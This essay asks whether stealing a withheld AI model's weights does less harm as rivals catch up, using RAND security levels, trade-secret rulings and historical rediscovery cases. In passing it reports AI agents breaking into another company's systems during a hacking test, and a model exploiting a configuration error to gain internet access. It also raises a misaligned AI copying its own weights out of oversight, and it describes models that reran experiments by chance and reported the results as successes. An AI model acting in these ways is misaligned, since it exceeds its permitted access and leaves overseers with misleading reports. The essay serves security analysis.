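# Does Stealing a Withheld AI Model Matter Less as Rivals Catch Up?

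## Withheld models, pauses and the argument that theft matters less with time

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers over months, on thousands of chips. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model. Developers sometimes finish a powerful model but withhold it because they think it is dangerous or do not yet trust it, and a long pause in AI development could leave them holding such a model for years. If someone stole the weights during that time, would a later theft do less damage than an earlier one? Protection against the best intelligence services is expensive and slow to build, so a developer would find a long pause easier to sustain if it could safely relax that protection after a few years.

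### What a thief gets, and what a thief still needs

In *Lock down the labs* (2024), from *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called a model "just a large file of numbers on a server". Those numbers, the model's weights, cost a great deal to produce and very little to copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the development cost of today's closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to RAND, GPT-4 also took thousands of GPU-years (one GPU-year is one graphics chip working for a year) and is rumoured to have used more than ten terabytes of training data. A thief who copies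 the weights doesn't have to assemble the money, chips and data, or work out the methods the researchers developed along the way.

RAND counted only two things that a thief who has the weights still needs. One is the computing power to run the model, which RAND priced in 2024 at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words. The other is the architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. An engineer can memorize that plan and leave with it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

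The price per word is low enough that a small group with a narrow purpose could run a stolen model for almost nothing, but running it at scale is expensive. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, pointed out that newer models often get their best results by computing for a long time on each question. A thief who wanted to use such a model as widely as its owner does would spend far more on running it than the owner had spent on training it. The thief would also need engineers to spread a file of several terabytes across many chips and keep it working without help from the developer's staff. A state with an AI industry already has such engineers, but a criminal gang may have to hire them.

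In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post on thieves' motives, Dave Banerjee suggests that a model's weights reveal its architecture but not much else about how the developer built it. Banerjee adds that an intruder skilled enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the research secrets too. Those secrets are harder to guard than weights. According to a later RAND report, a developer can gather weights in one place and lock them up, but know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

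The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of its day leaked and could not be recovered.

RAND sorted the protection of weights into five security levels, and defined each by the attackers it should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should likely stop |
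|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

RAND's benchmark requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have since started to turn it into a standard for data centres. In an undated talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. RAND did not specify which level a given model should have.

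### Holds and pauses

A withheld model is a finished model whose weights the developer does not release. A hold is the period during which the developer withholds them. Selected customers may still send the model questions during a hold, as long as the weights stay with the developer.

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. It gave partners in a defensive programme, Project Glasswing, access through what it called a gated research preview. The concern was that the model could be used for hacking. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser,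 and that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

OpenAI had a different reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company was not satisfied that it would stay within its authority while doing so. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Some models may never be meant for the public. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the models companies use internally to speed up their own research would be the most valuable for a rival state to steal.

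In a unilateral pause, one developer or country stops building its next, stronger models while others continue. OpenAI did this briefly and partially twice in 2026. That summer, OpenAI agents working through a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, the company again stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart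 about a month later.

Anthropic once promised to stop training if its models outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's reasoning concerned the drawback of one developer pausing alone. A coordinated pause would avoid this problem by binding all the main developers or countries at once. *AI breakout time* proposes a treaty between the United States and China modeled on the former nuclear deal with Iran.

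Withholding a model and pausing development can occur separately. A developer that withholds one model while training the next soon has a better model to protect, and the withheld one becomes less valuable by comparison. If the developer has paused, the withheld model remains its best for as long as the pause lasts. Competitors keep advancing during a unilateral pause, but they are supposed to stop too if the pause is coordinated. None of the examples from 2026 comes close to a pause of several years.

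### The argument in five premises

The argument that theft matters less with time depends on the withheld model's head start. This is how far it is ahead of the thief's own best model, measured in months of progress at the pace before the pause. If a thief is twelve months behind when the hold begins and keeps advancing at that pace, stealing the model on the first day saves twelve months of work, and stealing it six months later saves six. After a year, the thief has built a model that is just as good, so stealing the withheld one saves no time.

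Set out in full, with what would make each premise false, the argument runs:

1. The damage from a theft is mainly the head start that it hands over. This is false if a thief can do grave harm with the model however good everyone else's models are.
2. Rivals keep advancing during the hold. A coordinated pause that worked would make this false, and so would any other obstacle that stopped them, such as a shortage of chips.
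3. So the head start shrinks. It does not shrink if the progress happens somewhere the thief cannot use it, or leaves out the particular ability that led the developer to hold the model back.
4. Nothing else makes the stolen model more damaging meanwhile. This fails if cheaper computing, better software tools or new training methods let a thief get more out of the same old weights.
5. So the damage falls, and a long hold needs less security later than at its start. Even if the damage does fall, the conclusion is false when attackers improve faster than the prize loses value, since the same locks then give way more often.

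Whether rivals' progress shrinks the head start gained by stealing a withheld model depends on who the thief is. If the thief is a state with a strong AI industry, its own laboratories' progress closes the gap directly. A terrorist group has no laboratory, and another company matching the withheld model doesn't help the group if that company also keeps its weights secure. For the group, the gap closes only when somebody publishes a comparable open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download.

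The argument is strongest for published models. RAND left them out of its study because it saw no value in guarding particular copies of something everyone can have. Much the same holds for a secret model once an open one matches it in every respect that matters. Banerjee argues that if open models are only a couple of months behind the leaders, the leaders' weights have little market value. But Banerjee makes an exception for a model that nobody outside the developer has seen and that speeds up AI research, such as a hypothetical model that makes a laboratory's research five times as fast. A country that stole it could use it to overtake the developer, so the initial gap in months would understate the thief's gain. Banerjee also lists misuse. A thief can train away a model's refusals and use it for surveillance or weapons, and the value of that to the thief does not obviously depend on how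 close rivals are.

### GPT-4 in 2023 and now

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. A rival who had stolen its weights that spring would have saved the reported $78 million and the thousands of GPU-years, and could have run one of the strongest models without monitoring or refusals. The rival could also have trained smaller models on its answers, a technique called distillation. But the rival would still have needed the methods, data and chips to build a successor.

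Ord offers a way to estimate how the loss from a theft shrinks over time. If training stalls at about the scale of GPT-4, and further gains come from letting models compute longer on each question, then stealing weights of that class saves a thief only the cost of training such a model. Ord, citing the research group Epoch AI, says this cost falls about fourfold a year as chips and methods improve. Starting from $78 million, the saving after *t* years is 78 ÷ 4^*t* million dollars, which is about $20 million after one year, $5 million after two, and roughly $430,000 by December 2026, three years and nine months on. The last figure extends a 2024 estimate well past its date, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The formula also covers only thieves who could have trained the model themselves. A gang that could not have built GPT-4 at any price in 2023 would have gained an ability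 it had no way to buy.

Today even $430,000 is too much, because better models are free to download. The most direct comparison comes from a minor website, Intelligibberish (2026), which reports that Phi-4-mini, a downloadable Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, scores 74.4% on HumanEval, a test of writing short computer programs, against 67.0% for GPT-4 at its release. One coding test proves little, and a model that small surely knows fewer facts than GPT-4 did, but broader evidence points the same way. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open models an average of four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026, when GPT-4 was more than three years old. It also includes an earlier finding that models that fit on consumer graphics chips match the leading models within a year.

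Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the most capable open model that would fit on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 gigabytes of memory throughout. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the model's score on a fixed benchmark rose from 10 to 47, according to ailocal's *The Hardware Stood Still*. Doubling every two years would have brought it to about 20. GPT-4's weights take up terabytes, according to an estimate RAND cites. Somebody who stole them now would need a rack of servers to run a model worse than one that fits on a laptop. The weights might still interest a historian of the field, or perhaps a lawyer who wants to know what OpenAI trained the model on.

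GPT-4, however, is a favorable example for the argument. OpenAI's rivals never paused, and they could study GPT-4's answers from the first day because OpenAI sold access to it. GPT-4 also couldn't do anything very harmful. *Path to Astra* describes a more dangerous model, which found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Someone who stole that model's weights could start breaking into computers the same week, whether or not a rival had an equally good model.

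## What a thief gains: a head start over rivals and the power to do harm

Stolen weights save a thief time and give it the power to do damage, and people call both the "value" of the weights. If a gang uses a stolen model to lock a hospital's records, the hospital is no better off if two other companies have equally good models. The argument that theft matters less over time depends on the premise that most of the damage comes from the time the thief saves.

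### Counting the months

Let *L* be the number of months by which the withheld model leads the thief's own best model on the day the hold begins. Let *r* be the thief's catch-up rate, meaning its pace of progress during the hold as a fraction of the pace before it. A theft *t* months into the hold then hands over a head start of

*H*(*t*) = max(0, *L* − *r*·*t*)

The "max" stops the result from going below zero, since a thief that has already overtaken the withheld model gains no time by stealing it. With *L* = 7 and *r* = 1, a thief gains seven months by stealing the model on the first day, three months by stealing it after four months, and no time after seven. If the thief advances at only half the old pace (*r* = 0.5), a theft after four months gains five months, a theft after seven gains three and a half, and the head start runs out after fourteen. It runs out after *L*/*r* months, or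 never if *r* is zero, so how long it lasts depends heavily on how much a pause slows the thief as well as the developer.

The formula ranks all models on a single scale, but a laboratory can be further behind in some abilities than in others. It might be two months behind at writing software and a year behind at finding security flaws, so *L* differs for each ability. The most important *L* is the one for the ability that led the developer to withhold the model.

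Absolute harm is the damage a thief could do with the model, regardless of what models rivals have. Formulas of this kind don't measure it. It depends on what the model can do and on the thief's aims, skill and money. The theft causes this harm only if the thief couldn't have done the same damage with something they already had, such as an equally capable open-weight model.

### How courts price a head start

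American courts have been estimating the length of stolen head starts for about sixty years. In the leading case, *Winston Research Corporation v. Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company* (1965), Minnesota Mining's Mincom division had spent four years developing a tape recorder that recorded the intervals between signals with unusual accuracy. The project's head left, founded Winston Research with Mincom's former sales manager, hired many of the technicians and had an equally accurate machine in about fourteen months. By the time of the judgment, Mincom was putting its own machine on the market, where competitors could study it. Mincom wanted a permanent ban on Winston's use of its secrets, while Winston wanted no ban once the secrets were out. Judge Browning rejected both positions and upheld a two-year ban, roughly the time an honest competitor would have needed to build such a machine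 after the secrets became public.

The rule became standard, and *An Empirical Analysis of Permanent Injunction Life in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases* (Oswald, 2024) traces it into the Uniform Trade Secrets Act of 1979, a model law that forty-eight states have adopted. Under section 2(a), an injunction (a court order that forbids using the secret) ends when the secret no longer exists, but a court may extend it for an "additional reasonable period of time" to remove the commercial advantage gained by taking the secret. According to the official comment, the order should last as long as it takes to remove that advantage, and no longer.

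Courts also subtract the time that has already passed, as the formula does. In *Web Graphics Inc v. Jos Hunkeler Ltd*, the trial court refused a preliminary injunction because the head start had lasted four to six months and was over by January 1982. In *K-2 Ski Company v. Head Ski Co., Inc*, Judge Wallace (1974) approved the method behind a one-year ban for one manufacturing secret and a two-year ban for another. But Head had already spent 27 months under a temporary ban, so Wallace sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether those months had used up the penalty.

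Judges disagree about whose time to measure. Browning asked how long an honest competitor would have needed, and Wallace asked how long Head itself would have needed. The two can differ widely, as in a recent case about light sensors for phones. Intersil, a chip company, learned a competitor's sensor design during merger talks that collapsed in 2004, and used it. The competitor began selling a product containing the design in February 2005, and from then on anyone could have worked the design out in about a week. Intersil argued for a head start of seven months. *Federal Circuit on Trade Secret Remedies in AMS-OSRAM v. Renesas* (Crouch, 2025) reports that the appeals court upheld 26 months, because Intersil had little experience with such sensors and "lagged far behind the competition". Intersil could have worked out the design in a week, but it would have needed more than two years to build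 a working product around it.

AI laboratories differ in the same way. When somebody publishes the method behind a withheld model, a strong laboratory may be able to use it within weeks, while a weak one still lacks the chips and engineers. Stealing the finished weights therefore saves the weak laboratory more months, and theft continues to save it time for longer.

Some courts instead put a dollar value on the head start. Epic Systems, a software company, won $140 million from Tata Consultancy Services for the research and development costs that Tata had avoided, according to the American Bar Association's *The Debate Over Avoided Cost Damages in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases* (2026). Tata's expert had argued for 30 to 40% less, because labour is cheaper where Tata is based. This is similar to valuing stolen GPT-4 weights at the cost of training an equivalent model. The judge in that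 case also banned use of the information for only four years, because it would be worth little by then, Oswald notes. American appeals courts disagree on when an owner can claim avoided costs. The Supreme Court let stand a decision that the owner need not show any harm beyond what the taker gained, according to *Supreme Court Allows Circuit Split to Persist*, a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

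In practice judges seldom do the calculation. Oswald examined 53 federal cases from 2009 to 2022 that ended in a permanent injunction and found that only eleven of the injunctions had a set length, with a median of two years. The head-start rule played "at best a negligible role". Most judges issued an open-ended order and left the loser to return to court if circumstances changed. No court later ended or altered any of the 53 orders. If judges with both companies' records and paid experts mostly avoid estimating *L*, a developer trying to estimate it for a foreign intelligence service's laboratories should expect a very rough answer. An open-ended order also costs a court almost nothing to maintain, whereas guarding a data centre indefinitely is expensive.

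The legal rule is also limited as a guide to AI because it measures only what one competitor took from another. That is enough for an accurate tape recorder, which endangers nobody. But if a judge applied the rule to the theft of a model that can design weapons, it would leave out the harm people could do with the model, which is the larger part of the loss.

### Why anyone would steal weights

Banerjee's list of motives for stealing weights includes both kinds of gain. Four motives concern the head start: selling access to the model online, selling the weights to another government, learning how the developer built the model, and using it before the public can.

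Banerjee doubts that the first three would be worthwhile. A state such as Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. If it stole a model that OpenAI had not released, OpenAI could release its own best model and win the customers back. A developer that is withholding a model because it is dangerous can't respond this way without releasing the dangerous model. Another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build general AI would buy them, and free models a couple of months behind would lower the price. The thief could extract some research secrets by questioning the model if the developer had trained it on internal documents, but one reader commented on the post that developers probably don't include such material in the training data.

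That leaves using the model early, which Banerjee takes seriously only if the model speeds up AI research.

Misuse, such as mass surveillance or bioterrorism, belongs under absolute harm, and so does theft by the model itself. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims differ from those its developer intended, might copy its own weights to computers that nobody monitors. The danger in that case depends little on how far behind the nearest competitor is.

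The last motive is ideological. An activist might publish the weights because he thinks AI should be open to all. This would give every laboratory that was behind a head start and give everyone else the power to do harm.

Sorted this way, the list weakens the argument that theft matters less with time. Rivals' progress reduces the commercial motives, but Banerjee thinks those were weak to begin with. It also reduces the benefit of stealing a research model, which does support the argument, but it does much less to reduce the risk of misuse or escape.

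### The same theft for four thieves

Suppose four thieves each steal the same model four months into a hold, and everyone outside the developer keeps up the old pace, so *r* = 1. The leads in this table are invented.

| Thief | Lead at the start (*L*) | Head start from the theft | Absolute harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest rival laboratory | 3 months | None | Low, since it wants customers |
| State a year behind | 12 months | 8 months | High, with the staff and chips to use the model widely |
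| Criminal group | 7 months, compared with the best model it can download | 3 months | High for the people it attacks |
| Activist who publishes the weights | Does not apply | Whatever each person who downloads them gains | The combined harm of everyone who misuses them |

The rival laboratory had built an equally good model a month before the theft. It might learn something by comparing the two, but it would risk a lawsuit and its reputation for very little gain.

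The state gains eight months, and would gain ten if a shortage of chips had halved its pace. It can also use the model against other countries' networks or its own citizens, which it would want to do even if its own laboratories had caught up.

A head start is an odd measure for the criminal group, which has no rivals to beat and wants to get into a company's computers this week. After three months, the group could download a published model that does the job. The theft therefore lets it commit its crimes three months earlier, when victims might have used that time to repair their systems. But this assumes that somebody publishes a model with the dangerous ability on schedule. If every laboratory that reaches that ability also withholds its model, the group's own *r* is zero for that ability, however fast the laboratories advance, and even a theft in the fortieth month gives the group something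 it could not otherwise get.

The activist gains no time himself, but by publishing the weights he gives the state its eight months and the criminals their three, and the developer cannot take the file back. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish a stolen model, since the developer could prove where it came from. For example, the developer could train the model to react to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on the published copy. Activists have less to lose from exposure, but Banerjee thinks they are unlikely to succeed unless attacking computers becomes far easier than defending them.

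The premise that theft does harm mainly by giving the thief a head start therefore fits a rival laboratory best, which has the least reason to steal. The premise is only partly true for a state, and it is false for a criminal group unless open models soon match the withheld one.

### When a few months are worth more than a few months

Even where the head start is what matters, counting months can understate it. Banerjee's hypothetical model makes AI research five times as fast. If a thief with *L* = 7 and *r* = 1 steals it on the first day, the thief jumps seven months ahead and then makes five months' progress every month. Seven months later, the thief has advanced by 7 + 5 × 7 = 42 months, while a developer that has paused is still where it was on the first day. Without the theft, the thief would have advanced by only seven months and would just have built its own research model. The theft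 has therefore gained it 35 months of progress, or five times *L*.

The same calculation gives 15 months for a theft after four months, when the head start is down to three, and zero for a theft after seven. So a model that speeds up research does not stop the head start from shrinking, but each month the theft is delayed takes five months off the thief's gain. The factor of five is illustrative, and keeping it constant is a simplification. Better models might raise it, or research might get harder and lower it.

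A short lead can also win something that lasts. During its head start in the light-sensor case, Intersil won Apple's approval to supply the sensor for the iPod Touch. Many of the sales came after the head start had ended, but Crouch explains that the court made Intersil hand over the profits from all of them, more than $8.5 million, because they resulted from an approval it had won during the head start. A state with the best hacking model for a few months could similarly install hidden access in other countries' networks and keep it after everyone else had caught up.

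In that situation the damage falls suddenly rather than steadily as the head start shrinks. Suppose the state needs three months to get into the networks it wants. A ten-month head start is then no worse for those networks than a four-month one, but a two-month head start is much less serious. Waiting would bring the developer almost no benefit while the head start was longer than three months, and then a great deal at once when it dropped below that. Nobody can say in advance how long the thief needs.

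### What computing power limits

To gain the full 35 months, a thief would need about as many chips as the developer, which gets its fivefold speed-up by running very large numbers of automated researchers and their experiments. Suppose the thief has a fifth as many chips and the extra progress shrinks in proportion. The developer's speed-up of five is the normal pace plus four, so the thief's is the normal pace plus a fifth of four, or 1.8. A theft on the first day would then put the thief about 13 months ahead of where it would have been. That is much less than 35 months, but still nearly twice the original seven-month lead. A thief with hardly any chips would gain little more than the seven months, and even those would be of limited use to it.

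This is a good objection to the more alarming stories about stolen research models, and it also applies to watching a whole population or selling access to millions of customers. It is much weaker when the thief has a narrow purpose. At RAND's 2024 price, generating a million words with a stolen model would cost less than $7. If a newer model that computes for longer on each question cost a thousand times as much, the total would still be less than $7,000, and a gang could rent the machines. Once the gang had a list of unrepaired flaws or the design of a weapon, it would no longer need the model or the chips.

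## Independent rediscovery of secrets that others keep

The catch-up rate *r* measures how fast a rival advances during a hold, but not how it does so. Some of the progress comes from leakage, as competitors learn a developer's methods from its papers, its departing staff and the answers of models it sells. Even without leaks, a rival would still advance by working out many of the same things for itself, and this independent rediscovery lowers the value of a secret.

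Researchers rediscover each other's secrets largely because they have read the same things. Early in the Second World War, Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, published a paper on how to calculate a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that keeps a nuclear chain reaction going. He and a colleague, Otto Frisch, then worked out in secret that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium, not tons. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, started from the same paper and by 1941 had arrived at a figure of 10 kilograms. The historian David Holloway tells the story in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Peierls later recalled wondering whether to publish the paper.

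A secret also becomes easier to find once people know it exists. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas for a new kind of model, exactly one of them works, and testing each takes a year. On average, the laboratory will reach the right one after five and a half years. If a competitor announces such a model and its description rules out eight of the ideas, the average falls to a year and a half. This invented example leaves out the effect on funders, who are much more likely to pay for ten years of tests once they know that one must succeed.

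### The atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and American officials and scientists soon began guessing how long the Soviet Union would need to build one. The historian Michael Gordin collected many of these guesses in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and Steury (2005) traced the CIA's in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time needed | Bomb expected |
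|---|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves, head of the American project | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | 1952 to 1955 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves again | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years in complete secrecy | 1960 to 1965 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948 | 5 years | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |

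The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, CIA analysts had repeated their forecast of mid-1953.

Gordin noticed that the people with the most access to American secrets tended to predict that the Soviets would take the longest to build a bomb. Groves knew that the Americans and their allies controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and most other forecasters didn't. He was right that uranium and industry would hold the Soviets up more than physics. But he did not expect Stalin to put more than 600,000 people to work on the problem in a country that had just lost 26 or 27 million. A developer that remembers every difficulty it had in building a model could easily overestimate its lead in the same way.

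Soviet spies shortened the wait, but by less than people often suppose. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was more or less a copy. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated in 1950 that Fuchs had saved the Soviets one to two years, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Burr (2009), the editor of a collection of declassified documents on the test, gives the same estimate and cites Holloway's history of the Soviet project. The Carnegie Corporation (1995) summed up Holloway's view more loosely as "months or even years".

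Without the spies, the Soviet test would probably have come in 1950 or 1951, five or six years after the American one and about when Szilard, Bethe and Seitz expected it. Rediscovery would have ended the American monopoly anyway, and theft shortened it by perhaps a quarter.

The Soviets didn't need a spy to learn the most useful fact, that an atomic bomb could work. Steury lists the "incalculable advantage" of knowing this for certain among the things the CIA failed to allow for. A stolen British report had told Moscow in October 1941 that a bomb was feasible, but the Germans were advancing on the city, Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap, and nobody acted on the report. As late as May 1945, Beria and the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, asked Stalin for only about 400 more people. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima that August, Stalin made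 the bomb the state's first priority.

Uranium mattered about as much to the Soviet bomb project as information did. American ore could be 50% uranium or more, while the Soviets often had to use ore with 1 or 2%. In occupied Germany, Khariton helped find a hidden store of 100 tons of uranium oxide. Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor, and the lower estimates of the time spies saved on the whole project are also a year.

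A stolen secret can also be wrong. Fuchs gave the Soviets early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and their physicists worked on one of those designs until early 1954, when they gave it up as hopeless. They then found the idea that the Americans Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found in the spring of 1951. Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the Soviets also learned nothing of interest from the American test of November 1952. Their rediscovery came about three years after the American discovery, and the espionage may well have delayed it.

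### Public-key cryptography

Soviet physicists knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could be built, but the outsiders who reinvented public-key cryptography did not know that anyone had already invented it. Only shared knowledge and a shared problem can explain why it was invented twice.

Two people who want to exchange coded messages normally have to agree on a secret key first, and in the late 1960s the British armed forces were struggling to distribute theirs. Public-key cryptography avoids this problem. The receiver publishes a key that anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps private the only key that unlocks it. In 1969 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, saw that this would work with a "trapdoor function", a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to undo without an extra piece of information. Ellis couldn't find a suitable function, but Clifford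 Cocks, a young recruit, found one in November 1973. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is hard. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson added a related way for two people to agree on a key in public.

All of this stayed inside GCHQ. In 1976 the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea, along with a method very like Williamson's. According to a textbook account, *Non-secret encryption*, they were stuck where Ellis had been, without a practical trapdoor function. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published one that was essentially Cocks's. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie*, a short official biography, confirms that Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work. GCHQ disclosed it in 1997, and Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according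 to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

The outsiders therefore needed about seven years to match Ellis's idea, nearly four to match Cocks's and two to match Williamson's. They probably also had less to go on. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* describes an older scheme that had interested Ellis, in which the receiver did all the work and the sender needed no key. The American government had classified it. GCHQ kept its discovery secret for 24 years, although the same idea was publicly available in libraries for the last twenty.

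### How often people find the same software flaw

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often secrets are rediscovered, because people write histories of the secrets that somebody else found. Software flaws are more useful, since there are thousands of them and programmers keep records. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Intelligence agencies and private dealers stockpile zero-days, and somebody else could find any of them.

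*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, examined a private stockpile of about 200 zero-day software flaws. CyberScoop reported that outsiders had found 0.87% of a given stockpile after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after fourteen years. Flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years before somebody found, published and repaired them.

Later in 2017, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris) reported much higher figures, based on more than 2,600 records of flaws reported to software makers. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second, unconnected party also reported it. Rediscovery occurred for 195 of 1,798 serious flaws in the Chrome browser (10.8%) and 77 of 352 in the Android phone system (21.9%), but only 2 of 57 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The overall rate was 12.7%. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the second reports came within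 a month of the first.

An earlier draft by Herr and colleagues gave an even higher range, 15 to 20%, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. When they checked, they found that Google's automatic testing tool had filed some duplicates of its own reports, and that in other cases one person had reported the same flaw twice. They removed both kinds because neither was an independent discovery.

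Herr and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap with RAND to differences in data and method. RAND counted a flaw as rediscovered only when the second finder disclosed it, so its data would miss a foreign agency that found the same flaw and quietly used it. The blogger hboeck objected that nobody could know the true rate without seeing every other party's stockpile. RAND's figures are therefore probably too low. The flaws that Herr and colleagues studied had been reported, often for a reward, and other people looking for the same reward with the same tools are likely to find them too. A flaw that a spy agency values may need rarer skills. The periods also differ, because Herr and colleagues could observe a second report only until the maker announced a repair.

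Rediscovery seems to slow down with time in RAND's data. If outsiders had kept finding 5.7% of the remaining flaws each year, they would have found about 56% (1 − 0.943^14) after fourteen years. They actually found 40%. Presumably people find the easy flaws first, and the rest are in places where few think to look. A withheld model could likewise keep its lead longest in an unusual ability that nobody else has tried to develop.

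### AI laboratories that reach the same result

AI laboratories are more like the crowd searching Chrome for flaws than the owner of an obscure stockpile of them. They hire from the same universities, read the same papers and compete on the same tests, so they probably rediscover each other's secrets fairly often.

An early case is o1-preview, the first prominent model to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning and did not publish the training method, but it gave rivals a strong hint by announcing that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model did better with more time to think. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model in November and released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, with its weights and a paper on the method. This may not have been pure rediscovery, since OpenAI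 said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Anthropic gave its rivals a similar hint about hacking when it announced Mythos Preview in 2026, and OpenAI had a comparable model within months.

Two results in theoretical computer science from autumn 2026 are a cleaner example. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that any method for solving 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once, must in the worst case take time that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, with a machine-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core of it on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release,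 so it could not have learned the answer from that release. A thief who stole the algorithm from Anthropic on 16 October could have used it for ten days before OpenAI published one.

Then on 23 November Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The proofs show that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute a matrix's permanent, a quantity defined much like the determinant, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The shared date is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that already has a proof may rush to release it after seeing a competitor's. Still, both companies must already have had a proof or been very close to one.

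We can't estimate a rate of rediscovery from these coincidences any more than from the bomb, because people notice when two companies prove the same theorem but can't notice when one finds something the other has missed. Mathematics is also unusually open to rediscovery, since the famous questions are public and a computer can check the answers.

### Whether AI can reinvent a training method

The secrets behind a withheld model are less tidy than a theorem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment with something closer to those secrets, a recent training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The experimenters used two leading models that had never seen the paper introducing the method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU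 time and no internet access, and had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. The experimenters then compared the improvement with what Self-Distillation Policy Optimization had achieved.

GPT-5.6 Sol got 15% of the human gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Even that improvement seems to have come from older methods it already knew. Fable 5 got 2% by Epoch AI's figures, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training until chance produced a better score, then wrote up the results as successes.

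The experimenters also tested models that did know the answer, but having the idea was not enough, as with Intersil and the light sensor. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, rebuilt part of the method and got the best score, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after a few bad experiments. The experimenters gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it couldn't match the result either.

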